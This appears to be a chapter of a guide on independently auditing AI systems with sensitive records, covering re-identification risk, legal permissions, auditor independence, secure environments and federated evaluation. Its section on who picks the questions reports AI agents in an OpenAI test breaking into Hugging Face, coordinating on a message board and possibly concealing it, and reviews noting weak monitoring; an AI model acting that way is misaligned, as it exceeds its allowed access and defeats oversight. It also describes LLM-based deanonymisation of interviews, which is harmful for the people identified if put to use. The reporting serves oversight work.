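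Removing identifying details doesn't always prevent people from being recognised. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing such details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used ordinary AI tools with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to particular publications. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) found a much lower rate across the whole collection, with verified matches for 43 interviews, or 3.4%.

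Nobody outside the company could check the true identities, so Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best AI configurations each identified the person in 47 to 48% of these interviews. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews where AI had identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of that sample.

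Three models also named 15 to 28% of the people without web search, using what they had learned in training. TREs normally cut off the internet, but a model that an evaluator brings inside may already hold enough information to recognise someone with a public profile. Most patients have left far less about themselves online than the people in this test, so models should recognise them much less often.

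Jiang and colleagues used standard software to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. They then trained a small language model to guess six facts from what remained: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether the area was rich or poor, and the month and year of the note. To identify the patient, they looked up everyone on a patient list who fitted the guesses and picked one at random. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common values.

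The attack assumed that the intruder had a complete list of patients, which few outsiders would have. But the model was small and of a type released in 2018, and a real intruder could use other knowledge to narrow down the candidates. The 0.34% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a current model could do. The findings on where the information came from are more lasting. The model could predict a patient's borough almost as well from de-identified notes as from the originals, scoring 78 and 83 on a scale where guessing scores 50. Predictions from the diagnosis alone scored 59, so the diagnosis reveals a little, but Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the risk to details that count as non-sensitive, such as a patient's hobbies. Removing names more thoroughly would leave both the diagnosis and these details in the notes.

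### Lowering the risk, and the price for small groups

Data holders can make records less distinctive before an evaluator sees them. UK Biobank withholds exact birth dates, the names of hospitals, rare occupations and unedited free text. It gives locations only on request, to the nearest square kilometre or a similar area, and uses larger squares where few people live. Each of these steps limits what an audit can find, usually most of all for the smallest groups.

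Making dates less precise is often the way to protect people with the least loss of useful information. In the worked example, replacing the operation date with the year and dropping the birth month raised the expected number of matches from 0.002 to 8. An audit rarely needs exact dates to compare error rates between groups, but it does need them to check whether a model got worse after a software update. A model that predicts readmission to hospital may need the number of days since discharge. The data holder can calculate such intervals in advance and withhold the dates, although a long series of intervals can be as distinctive as the dates.

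The same coarsening protects minorities less. Suppose 90% of the participants belong to one ethnic group and 2% to another, and the outsider knows the woman's ethnicity, birth month and year, and the year of her operation. The chance that someone else matches is 46% if she belongs to the majority and about 1% if she belongs to the minority. To protect the minority equally well, the data holder would have to coarsen their records far more, even though a fairness audit needs those records most.

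Removing columns has a similar problem. An evaluator can usually do without occupation or postcode, but she can't compare ethnic groups without ethnicity. The data holder might merge small groups into larger ones, but a combined "Asian" category could hide that a model works well for Indian patients and badly for Bangladeshi ones. Simulated audits by Zaccour and colleagues showed that removing columns the model uses as inputs can also distort its predictions.

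Some data holders keep the columns and withhold rare combinations instead. The eye-screening team planned for about 300 cases of proliferative disease among Black patients. Splitting these by sex, three age bands and five levels of deprivation would give 30 combinations, with an average of ten cases each. If the data holder counted the diagnosis as something outsiders might know and withheld every combination with fewer than 11 people, the evaluator would lose many of the cases she had asked for.

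Removing free text rules out some audits. An evaluator can't test a model that summarises clinic notes without notes, and Ford and colleagues point out that mental health records are mostly free text. De-identification software keeps the text but removes identifiers from it, and the best programs find 97 to 99% of them. Some programs replace real names with invented ones, so that a reader can't tell which names the software missed. But *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that de-identification errors can change clinically relevant facts, and the model would then be tested on a record that no longer matches the real patient. Invented names also spoil any test of whether a model treats patients differently because of their names, unless the replacements suggest the same ethnicity as the originals.

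Images need their own assessment. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that software can tell whether two chest X-rays taken years apart belong to the same patient. Someone who holds a named X-ray could therefore search the data for a match. In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Jwa, 2026), experts rated 34 types of brain imaging data and considered 38 to 67% of them safe to share with minimal restrictions. Nobody tested these judgements by trying to identify people from the data.

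Sampling is the simplest step. If the data holder releases a random tenth of the records, any given person is probably not among them, and an outsider who finds a single match can't be sure it is the right person. But the sample would contain only about 30 of the 300 cases. If the model detects 27 of these, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 73% to 98%, compared with 86% to 93% for the full set. The evaluator could restore the precision by asking for every record from the small group and a sample of the rest, but that would remove the protection from the people who are easiest to recognise.

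The alternative is to keep the detail and control who sees it and where. Ford and colleagues conclude that the risk from de-identified notes in a secure environment is "very low". They multiply the probabilities that the software misses an identifier, that a reader recognises it as real, and that an ill-intentioned person gets access. They argue that the last two are close to zero. Their calculation leaves out patients who could be recognised from their stories even if the software removed every identifier, although the paper discusses such cases elsewhere. An approved evaluator could also come across someone she knows. But a secure environment does stop users from bringing in a second dataset to match against the first, which is how most large-scale attacks work.

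Any estimate will become outdated as models improve and more information about people appears online. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre urged UK Biobank to regularly repeat its planned review of the risk. An evaluator who wants to use the same records again a year later should expect the data holder to reassess the risk.

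## Getting permission and keeping the evaluator independent

Once an evaluator knows which records she needs and the data holder has estimated the risk, the audit needs approval, usually from several bodies. These approvals do little to protect her from a company that dislikes her findings, so she also has to negotiate terms that keep the audit independent.

### The approvals, in order

An evaluator first needs a legal ground for using personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or under the UK's own version of it. If the data is sensitive, such as data on health or ethnicity, she must also qualify for a further exception. She can't realistically ask a million screening patients for consent, so she will usually rely on the exceptions for scientific research, public health or statistics.

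Next she states her purpose, and the permission covers only that purpose. "Research on AI in eye care" is too vague for a committee to judge. From "comparing how often eight systems miss referable disease in three ethnic groups", the committee can work out which columns she needs and when she will be finished. But if the systems turn out to fail on images from one type of camera, she may need an amendment before she can find out why, because the wording is so narrow.

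An ethics or public-benefit review then weighs the value of the audit against the intrusion. How the project is classified can affect which review it needs. In the NHS, research on patients' data generally goes to a research ethics committee, while an evaluation of an existing service generally does not. An AI audit could plausibly be either, so the evaluator should settle its classification before filling in any forms.

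The data holder checks the users' skills and training, and typically also wants an employer to take responsibility for them. The employer signs a contract that names the users, sets an end date and limits what they may take out. If a third party owns the model, it will want its own agreement with the evaluator, and that agreement poses the greatest risk to her independence.

Sanctions come last, starting with loss of access and going up to prosecution. In the UK, it is a crime to re-identify people in de-identified data without the consent of the body responsible for it, although the law has a defence for people who test whether the de-identification works.

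### The EU's health data route

The European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327) will create a common EU route to health records for purposes other than treating the patient. It entered into force on 26 March 2025, but its main rules on such uses apply only from 26 March 2029, or from 2031 for some data, including genetic data. Until then, evaluators depend on national arrangements.

The Regulation explicitly permits this kind of AI audit. It allows "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including those in medical devices and AI systems, as scientific research related to health or care. The research must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. An evaluator applies to a health data access body, the national authority that issues permits. The body has three months to decide on a complete application and can extend this by another three. If totals would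 answer the evaluator's question, the evaluator can request an anonymised statistical answer instead and never handle the records.

With a permit, she works in a "secure processing environment", the Regulation's name for a TRE. Only people named in the permit may enter, each with their own login, and the operator must keep logs of their access for at least a year. They may download only non-personal data. The European Commission has until March 2027 to set the detailed technical requirements. These requirements could affect how easily she can bring in a model, which matters more to her than to a researcher who only wants to run a regression.

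A user who re-identifies someone or takes out personal data risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and exclusion for up to five years. Users must also publish their results within 18 months of finishing. That duty protects an evaluator, because a hospital or vendor that asked her to withhold a bad result would be asking her to break the law. However, the Regulation gives access only to the records, so a vendor can still refuse to supply its model.

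### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act contains an exception that seems suited to fairness audits. It lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, restrict access to the special-category data, and delete it after correcting the bias.

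Yet the exception is for providers, who make the systems, and it bars them from passing the data to other parties. An outside evaluator could probably rely on it only by working on the provider's behalf, which weakens her independence. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would extend the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk, but even this wider version is not designed for outside evaluators. The proposal would also postpone the rules for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, so anyone relying on the exception needs to check the wording and dates in force when she applies.

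The Digital Services Act gives outsiders a right to private data, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, "vetted researchers" can obtain this data to study systemic risks, such as those to minors or elections, and whether the platform's countermeasures work. They apply to a national regulator, which sends the request to the platform. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security problem, but it must propose another way to provide the data.

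This would suit an audit of a platform's recommendation system, but it would not help an evaluator who wants a hospital's records or the logs of a chatbot that the Commission has not designated as part of a very large platform or search engine.

### The UK's separate routes

An evaluator who wants to test a model on NHS England's records applies to NHS England, which may share data only for purposes connected with health and care. If she needs confidential information that identifies patients and can't get their consent, she also needs legal support under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, an independent committee, advises on applications for this support. Evaluators who work on de-identified records in a TRE can often do without it.

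For most other government records, the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public bodies share de-identified data for research. The researcher, the project and the secure environment each need accreditation, and unlawful disclosure is punishable by up to two years in prison. But the Act doesn't require departments to share data, so a department that suspects its benefit-fraud model is biased can refuse an evaluator's request.

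### Foresight and the limits of a permission

Foresight is an AI model that predicts a patient's next medical events from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a national version inside NHS England's secure data environment, on de-identified records of about 57 million people. They had permission for research related to COVID-19. The records included data from general practitioners (GPs), which NHS England began collecting during the pandemic for planning and research.

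When the project became widely known in May 2025, the bodies that represent GPs on data matters objected. They had not known about it, and they questioned whether GPs had supplied the data for a purpose that included training such a model. NHS England paused the project within weeks.

The researchers had a reasonable defence, since NHS England had approved the work, the records never left the secure environment, and the pilot was restricted to COVID-19. But a model that learns from tens of millions of medical histories can also predict heart attacks and cancers, and its makers hoped it would eventually do so. The GPs' objection was therefore about the project's purpose, so technical security could not resolve it. In terms of the Five Safes, people disagreed about whether the project was safe, even though the setting may have been.

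An evaluator would face the same problem if, for example, she wanted to test whether Foresight predicts heart attacks equally well for Black and White patients. The records and the model are already in the same place, but permission for COVID-19 research would not cover her test. She would need new permission unless the original application had included such audits. She should also consult the people who supplied the records, since part of the GPs' complaint was that nobody had told them.

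### Who is left out

Official routes favour universities. Under the European Health Data Space, any person or organisation can apply, but a journalist would have to present an investigation as scientific research and convince the authority that she can handle the data. The Digital Services Act requires vetted researchers to belong to a research organisation. A campaign group that does some research may not qualify, although a separate provision gives non-profit researchers access to data already public on a platform.

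Foreign evaluators face further obstacles. The Health Data Space broadly requires an applicant's home country to offer European applicants comparable access, and countries outside the EU can't automatically join its shared infrastructure. Data holders may also refuse to allow logins from abroad.

These exclusions matter because the people they shut out often find the problem first, as journalists did in the Dutch student-grant case. They can work with a qualifying university, but the university then becomes responsible for the data and will want a say in what they publish.

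### Who picks the questions

Registry applicants propose their own questions, and a committee decides whether to allow them. A company that holds the data and owns the model can set the questions itself. In a well-documented example from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

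No law forced OpenAI to let anyone investigate. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which defines reportable incidents narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. OpenAI still invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in detail.

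The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions, including which models took part, how the agents worked together and whether they concealed what they did. The agreement excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the planned fixes would help. OpenAI addressed some of these questions in its own report, which Fortune says showed that its monitoring was inadequate. But the investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit.

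OpenAI also chose the first evidence the investigators saw. It planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more transcripts. By the end they had about 1,300, which they estimated captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board the agents used to coordinate. The extra visits changed the investigators' understanding. For instance, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

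Two other limits would have been harder to fix. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. An evaluator who depends on the company's own model to analyse the evidence should at least check a sample by hand or repeat some of the work with another model.

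METR wants more access than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators need to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, and interview staff. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Who may redact, and who may publish

Companies have legitimate reasons to remove details such as trade secrets or information that would help an attacker from a report. But readers can't tell whether a company also removed evidence that mattered. METR's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the terms vary.

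| Assessment | Evidence the evaluators saw | Company's power over the report | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI breach, August | Transcripts, agents' messages, interviews with staff | Could redact non-public information, except the broad scope and terms | Some details, with important redactions noted |
| Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication and redact any part | Nothing |
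| AI-driven research at Anthropic, November | Non-public company information | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, and could not have known it.

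Anthropic didn't use its veto, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the draft. But even an unused veto can influence a report, because evaluators know about it while they write.

Anthropic changed its terms that month. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the results. It can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

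The heaviest redactions in the table came after this change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could state its broadest conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for them, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. As a result, outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The redactions are partly a result of better access, because the more secrets evaluators see, the more a company will want to remove from their report.

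A clause in METR's contract with Anthropic reduced the damage from redactions by giving METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Every audit contract should contain such a clause, because it lets the evaluator tell readers which parts of the argument they can't check, without revealing company secrets.

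The right to publish matters most when the findings are unfavorable. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, METR said that a February 2026 report did not "adequately" support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Before they start, evaluators need written permission to publish such findings, because a company has little reason to grant it afterwards.

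Data holders can suppress results too. A hospital that has just bought a model may not want to hear that it works badly, and its staff may decide which results can leave the TRE. The contract should allow output checkers to block a result only if it risks revealing facts about individuals. If they refuse a table, they should have to explain the risk and let the evaluator submit a safer version.

### Who pays

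According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In the OpenAI investigation, the free use was worth about $400,000. Free use is less troubling than a fee because the evaluators can't keep it as income, but they could not have done the work without it.

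Evaluators also face pressure to stay on good terms with the companies they evaluate. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR relies on good relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and say this affected judgment calls in drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Most evaluators who need to be invited back probably feel similar pressure. A legal right of access would remove it, but a ban on fees would not.

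Brundage and colleagues propose several partial remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. The public could get a redacted report while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, received the full one. This last remedy would have helped with METR's November assessment, because someone outside the company's management could have checked whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusions.

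### Protecting the model without controlling the audit

A company may refuse broad access because it fears that someone will steal its model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to define that fear more precisely in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence and security think tank RUSI. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, one of the companies with an interest in the findings, helped to fund the project.

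The framework rates six kinds of access, from sending queries to inspecting a model's internals or its training data, against seven security risks. Some risks, such as theft of the model or accidental exposure, are obvious, but others are easy to overlook. "Capability reconstruction" means someone learns enough to recreate part of what the model can do, and "access persistence" means an evaluator's access outlasts the evaluation. The severity ratings are experts' indicative judgements, so a company should not treat them as measured probabilities.

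An evaluator can ask which risk each restriction addresses. If the company fears that her login will be stolen, it can issue one that works only from a particular machine and expires when the test ends. If it fears that the model's weights will be stolen, she may be able to run the model without copying them. Hurel and colleagues divide such controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures and assign responsibility to the developer, the evaluator or both. None of these risks justifies the company choosing her questions or asking her to remove an embarrassing error rate.

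## Bringing the model to the data

Once an evaluator has permission, the model is usually brought to the records, because sensitive records are harder to move. The eye-screening vendors installed their systems at a London hospital trust for a single study, while Sweden has built a permanent platform that can test each new version of a product.

### A platform linked to a cancer register

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists examine every mammogram (breast X-ray), and several companies sell AI systems that could take over part of this work. *VAI-B* (Cossío, Schurz and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform for comparing these systems. The platform combines images and radiologists' decisions from three regions with diagnoses from the national quality register for breast cancer. The register shows which women turned out to have cancer, including those the radiologists had cleared.

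The hospitals replaced patients' identities with codes and sent the images to a closed cloud environment. Engineers from three AI companies had already installed their systems there and checked that they ran. The engineers lost access once the systems started processing the patients' images. Diagnoses and radiologists' decisions stayed on a separate server at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, where researchers compared them with the AI scores. The companies never saw the images, diagnoses or decisions, and the researchers could not open the companies' software.

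However, the images left the hospitals for servers in Germany, and Cossío and colleagues expect that countries outside Europe might have legal trouble joining. A hospital that can't send its records elsewhere has to run the model on its own machines.

### From package to score

The model owner first packs the model into a container, a bundle that includes all the software it needs to run. The bundle must be complete because most TREs have no internet connection, and a program that tries to download a missing component or check its licence online will stop.

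The data holder's staff then inspect the files. Some file formats hold only numbers, but others can run hidden commands when somebody opens them. The *LC LLM Model Download Decision Guide* from LLNL, an American government laboratory, rates the "safetensors" format as low risk and the older files of PyTorch, a popular programming library, as high risk. A model trained on sensitive data elsewhere may also bring some of that data in with it, so HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* requires the researcher to show that the data is allowed in.

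No scan can prove that a large model is harmless, so isolation is a more important safeguard than scanning. LLNL recommends blocking the model's outbound internet access. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* recommends first running the model in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of a computer, with test data instead of sensitive data.

Next, the evaluator confirms which version of the model she has. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file does. If the model owner registers the hash before the test, the data holder can recalculate it to check whether the file has changed since. But a match doesn't prove that customers use the same file, because the owner could have registered a version made for the audit. A hospital that already uses the product can supply better evidence by calculating the hash of its own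 copy. The comparison should include the settings, such as the score above which the system raises an alarm.

During the run, the model should receive only what it would receive in normal use. It writes its predictions to a file, and a separate program that the evaluator controls compares them with the true outcomes. The evaluator should decide beforehand how to count cases that a model fails to process. If she leaves them out, a model that rejects every difficult case will look better than one that attempts them all.

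After the test, the data holder can delete the model or keep it. Deleting it protects the model owner's trade secrets, but keeping it lets someone repeat the test if the owner disputes the result. One compromise is to delete the model but keep its hash, settings and individual predictions inside the TRE, so that the evaluator can at least recalculate the measures. The used container should not go back to the owner, because its logs and temporary files may contain patients' data.

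### Admission rules and computing power

TREs differ in whether they allow models in, and their rules change quickly. In December 2025, UK LLC let researchers bring in a model if they named it in their application and explained how they would keep its use within the approved project. They could never take a model out, which is a serious obstacle for developers but hardly affects evaluators, who need only the scores.

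By May 2026, UK LLC had banned imports, which removed the half of that policy that made audits possible. Genomics England, which holds genetic and health data on NHS patients, has rules close to UK LLC's old ones. Its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* lets researchers import a trained model after a review and export suitable test statistics, but not export the model. OpenSAFELY is stricter about methods. Its *Permitted methods policy* rules out neural networks, random forests and large language models, so an evaluator could not run most modern AI systems there.

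Even a TRE that admits a model may not be able to run it. Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. According to *NHS Secure Data Environments, University Compute Infrastructure, and the UK's International Competitiveness*, most of the NHS's regional secure data environments lack the GPU capacity that modern AI research needs. Those that have it typically bundle it with commercial cloud services at four to ten times the price of equivalent capacity elsewhere.

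This matters less for some audits than for others. The Swedish platform took 10 to 15 seconds per examination for each system, so one machine could process 100,000 examinations in 12 to 17 days. A language model with 70 billion parameters is more demanding, needing 140 gigabytes of memory just for its weights at two bytes per parameter. Compressing each parameter to four bits, which is called quantisation, reduces this to 35 gigabytes. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) cautions that quantisation may change a model's outputs, in which case the evaluator would be testing something slightly different from the product.

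Some data holders could rent computing power without giving the supplier access to their records. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes isolated environments at the Swiss national supercomputing centre, where only the institution that owns the data holds the encryption keys.

The evaluator can also choose a smaller sample. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) compared two samples from the Swedish platform. One had about 41,000 examinations from 2017, and the other had the same 867 cancer cases but only five healthy examinations per cancer case. After weighting, the smaller sample gave statistically similar results with about an eighth of the images. Using fewer images saves computing time and exposes far fewer women's records.

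### Models that stay on their maker's servers

TREs restrict internet access because malware can come in and data can leak out, as King's College London's *Risk awareness* explains. This is an inconvenience for a model that fits into a container. But companies offer many of the most capable models only through an API, a connection over which customers send queries to the company's servers and receive answers. To test such a model on clinic notes, the evaluator would have to send the notes to the model owner, who would then have both the patients' records and the test questions.

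There are three main ways to deal with this.

| Option | What the data holder has to trust | Main weakness of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Test an open-weight model, which anyone can download | Its own file checks and isolation | The results don't apply to closed models |
| Install a copy of the owner's model locally | Its isolation of software that it can't inspect | The copy may differ from the product |
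| Use the owner's service under a contract that forbids it to keep the data | The owner's word, staff and security | The owner can recognise the test or change the model |

An open-weight model is the easiest to control. The Department for Business and Trade's *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025) describes a British ministry that runs such models itself for security, so running one does not require a specialist laboratory. Testing an open-weight model answers the evaluator's question only if the hospital uses, or might use, that model. A good result is weak evidence of how a closed model sold for the same task would perform.

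A local copy is usually the best choice for a closed model, but the model's owner has to trust the data holder not to steal it. Makers of small medical systems often accept this risk, as the vendors in London and Sweden did. A company whose most valuable asset is a large general-purpose model would lose much more if it were stolen.

A no-retention contract leaves the data holder most exposed. It can forbid the model's owner to store the records or train on them, and a court can punish a breach, but the data holder usually can't see whether the owner complies. But the added risk may be small if the hospital already sends similar notes to the same service for patient care. The hospital would still have to check that its permission covers testing. The evaluator should insist on a fixed version of the model, since a commercial model can change without notice. An audit is a poor reason for a hospital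 to start sending patients' notes to the owner.

### One model, many hospitals

A test at one hospital shows how a model performs there. To find out whether the model works elsewhere, an evaluator can send the same container to many hospitals and collect only the scores. This method is called federated evaluation.

MedPerf, an open platform from the non-profit MLCommons, brings models to hospital data using three containers. The first converts each hospital's records to a common format and checks them for errors. The second runs the model, and the third compares its predictions with the correct answers. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) explains that the central server coordinates the work and stores results, but holds no patient records or model code. Hospital staff approve each run and check the scores before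 uploading them. The earlier design described in *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021) also required hashes for models and datasets and denied new code any network access.

The hospitals reveal much less this way than they would by training a model together, because a score contains far less information than an update to a model's weights. The model owner takes on more risk, since every hospital receives a copy of the model. MedPerf's developers planned to support protections such as secure enclaves. They also say that MedPerf can test API models if the container holds a program that forwards the records to a service that guarantees compliance with health privacy law, such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. But that program would need a network connection, and the records would leave the hospital.

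The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge used MedPerf on a large scale in 2022. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report on 41 models that outlined glioblastomas, an aggressive kind of brain tumour, on scans of 2,625 patients at 32 institutions on six continents. Each outline's score measures its overlap with an expert's outline, and is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. If the model and the expert each mark 100 cubic millimetres and share 80 of them, the score is 0.8. Two experts' outlines typically score about 0.83 against each other.

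The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most hospitals, but at several others most models scored lower. The best models scored about the same at any one hospital, and their scores varied much more from hospital to hospital. A hospital choosing among them would therefore learn more from a test on its own scans than from the overall ranking. The top model failed on some patients even at hospitals that had supplied other scans for its training.

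Zenk and colleagues often could not explain these failures because they had little information about the patients or scanners, and many institutions could not share images. In the scans they could see, models missed small tumours separate from the main one and mistook other diseases for swelling around the tumour. Federated evaluation makes it fairly easy to find where a model fails, but someone has to look at the records to explain the failure.

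Organising the evaluation took more effort than running the models. The team tested every container in isolation and converted them all to another format because some hospitals banned the original one. Setting up the sites took weeks of emails and video calls, and technical problems still left five institutions with incomplete results. By comparison, running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one GPU, or a little over a minute per model for each patient.

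### Different data preparation at each site

When nobody can see all the records, mistakes in preparing them are easy to miss. MLCommons calls data preparation a major bottleneck, and notes that each hospital typically uses its own expert to mark the tumours, and that these experts vary in experience. One of the challenge's organisers inspected the expert outlines for 1,201 patients whose data the institutions could share, and found major errors in 125 (10.4%). Some outlines were empty, some scans were duplicates, and in 43 cases the expert had marked blood as tumour. Leaving out the faulty cases did not change the results significantly, but more than half of the test cases were never inspected this way.

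Hospitals could do part of the checking themselves. When Zenk and colleagues ranked the cases by how well a leading model agreed with the expert, the lowest fifth contained 54% of the major errors. A hospital could rank its own cases the same way without sharing any scans, then ask a second expert to review those at the bottom. It should not just delete them, since many of the disagreements will be the model's mistakes.

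A subtler problem with the challenge was that experts at many hospitals started from outlines drawn by earlier AI models and corrected them. If an expert missed an error, a new model that made the same error would get credit for it.

### Outcome labels that reflect past care

An evaluator needs to know what was wrong with each patient, but the records show only what doctors found. When radiologists call a woman back after breast screening, she gets further tests, and any cancer soon appears in the register. A cancer they miss may not appear for years. An evaluator who counts only cancers diagnosed soon after screening is therefore mostly counting the ones the radiologists caught.

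Schurz and colleagues measured the size of this effect by varying how long after screening a diagnosis still counted and calculating, for each period, the share of cancers the radiologists had detected.

| Diagnoses counted within | Cancers the radiologists had detected |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% |
| 24 months | 73% |
| 36 months | 54% |
| 48 months | 33% |

The radiologists' decisions were the same in every row. With a 12-month limit, the radiologists clearly outperformed all three AI systems, but with a 36-month limit, the systems performed about as well as the radiologists. If an AI system flags a cancer that doctors find two years later, the flag counts as a false alarm under the 12-month limit. Schurz and colleagues think this bias probably explains an earlier review's finding that 94% of AI systems were less accurate than radiologists.

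A longer limit also has a drawback, because some of the cancers diagnosed later did not exist at the time of the screening. No limit is exactly right, so an evaluator should report results for several. This requires records with diagnosis dates over many years, which is a strong reason to use a register. More follow-up would not have fixed the Dutch student-grant data, because the agency had looked for misuse mostly among students with a migration background.

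### A tested version that differs from the deployed one

A model can perform differently after the audit even if its file is unchanged. Most breast-screening systems give each mammogram a score, and the hospital chooses a threshold above which a woman needs further examination. The right threshold depends partly on the X-ray machine. Schurz and colleagues simulated a hospital setting the threshold on images from one manufacturer's machines and then applying it to images from another's.

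| Threshold set on | Used on | Change in cancers detected | Change in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE images | Philips images | +11% to +33% | +63% to +442% |
| Philips images | GE images | −13% to −33% | −39% to −78% |

The ranges cover the three AI systems. In the worst case, a hospital using the wrong threshold would have more than five times as many false alarms as with the right one, or would find a third fewer cancers, even though nobody had changed the software. Machines were the largest source of error in the study, but performance also differed between two regions that both used GE equipment.

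These were simulations, but later studies point the same way. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested one commercial system on three devices in Switzerland and found that its performance varied considerably, though they had only 130 cancers to test it on. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) covers a Google system that did well on 115,973 past NHS mammograms. When the researchers ran it on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect the patients' care, its scores had shifted enough to require a new threshold.

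Some hospitals already set the threshold locally. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), the vendor offered six settings, and researchers in Scotland used past images from the same screening programme to adjust the ones they chose before going live. An audit report should therefore give the threshold and the equipment as well as the software version. A hospital can also keep a fixed set of past cases with known outcomes and rerun it after every software update. When it replaces an X-ray machine, it can't use the old images to check the threshold and has to collect new ones first.

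## Sending code to records the evaluator cannot see

If a data holder can't let an evaluator into a TRE to see the records, the evaluator can send code to run on them instead. This remote execution works best when the model's decisions or recommendations have already been logged, because the code can analyze the log without anyone having to install the model.

### From mock data to a result

OpenMined, a non-profit, makes free software called PySyft for this purpose. OpenMined's tutorial *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* takes the reader through each step.

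Suppose an evaluator wants to know which topics a social network's recommender puts at the top of people's feeds. The company loads its log onto a server and publishes a mock version beside it. She downloads the mock table and uses it to write and test a short program:

```python
def top_posts_by_topic(feed):
    top = feed[feed["rank"] == 1]
    return top.groupby("topic").size()
```

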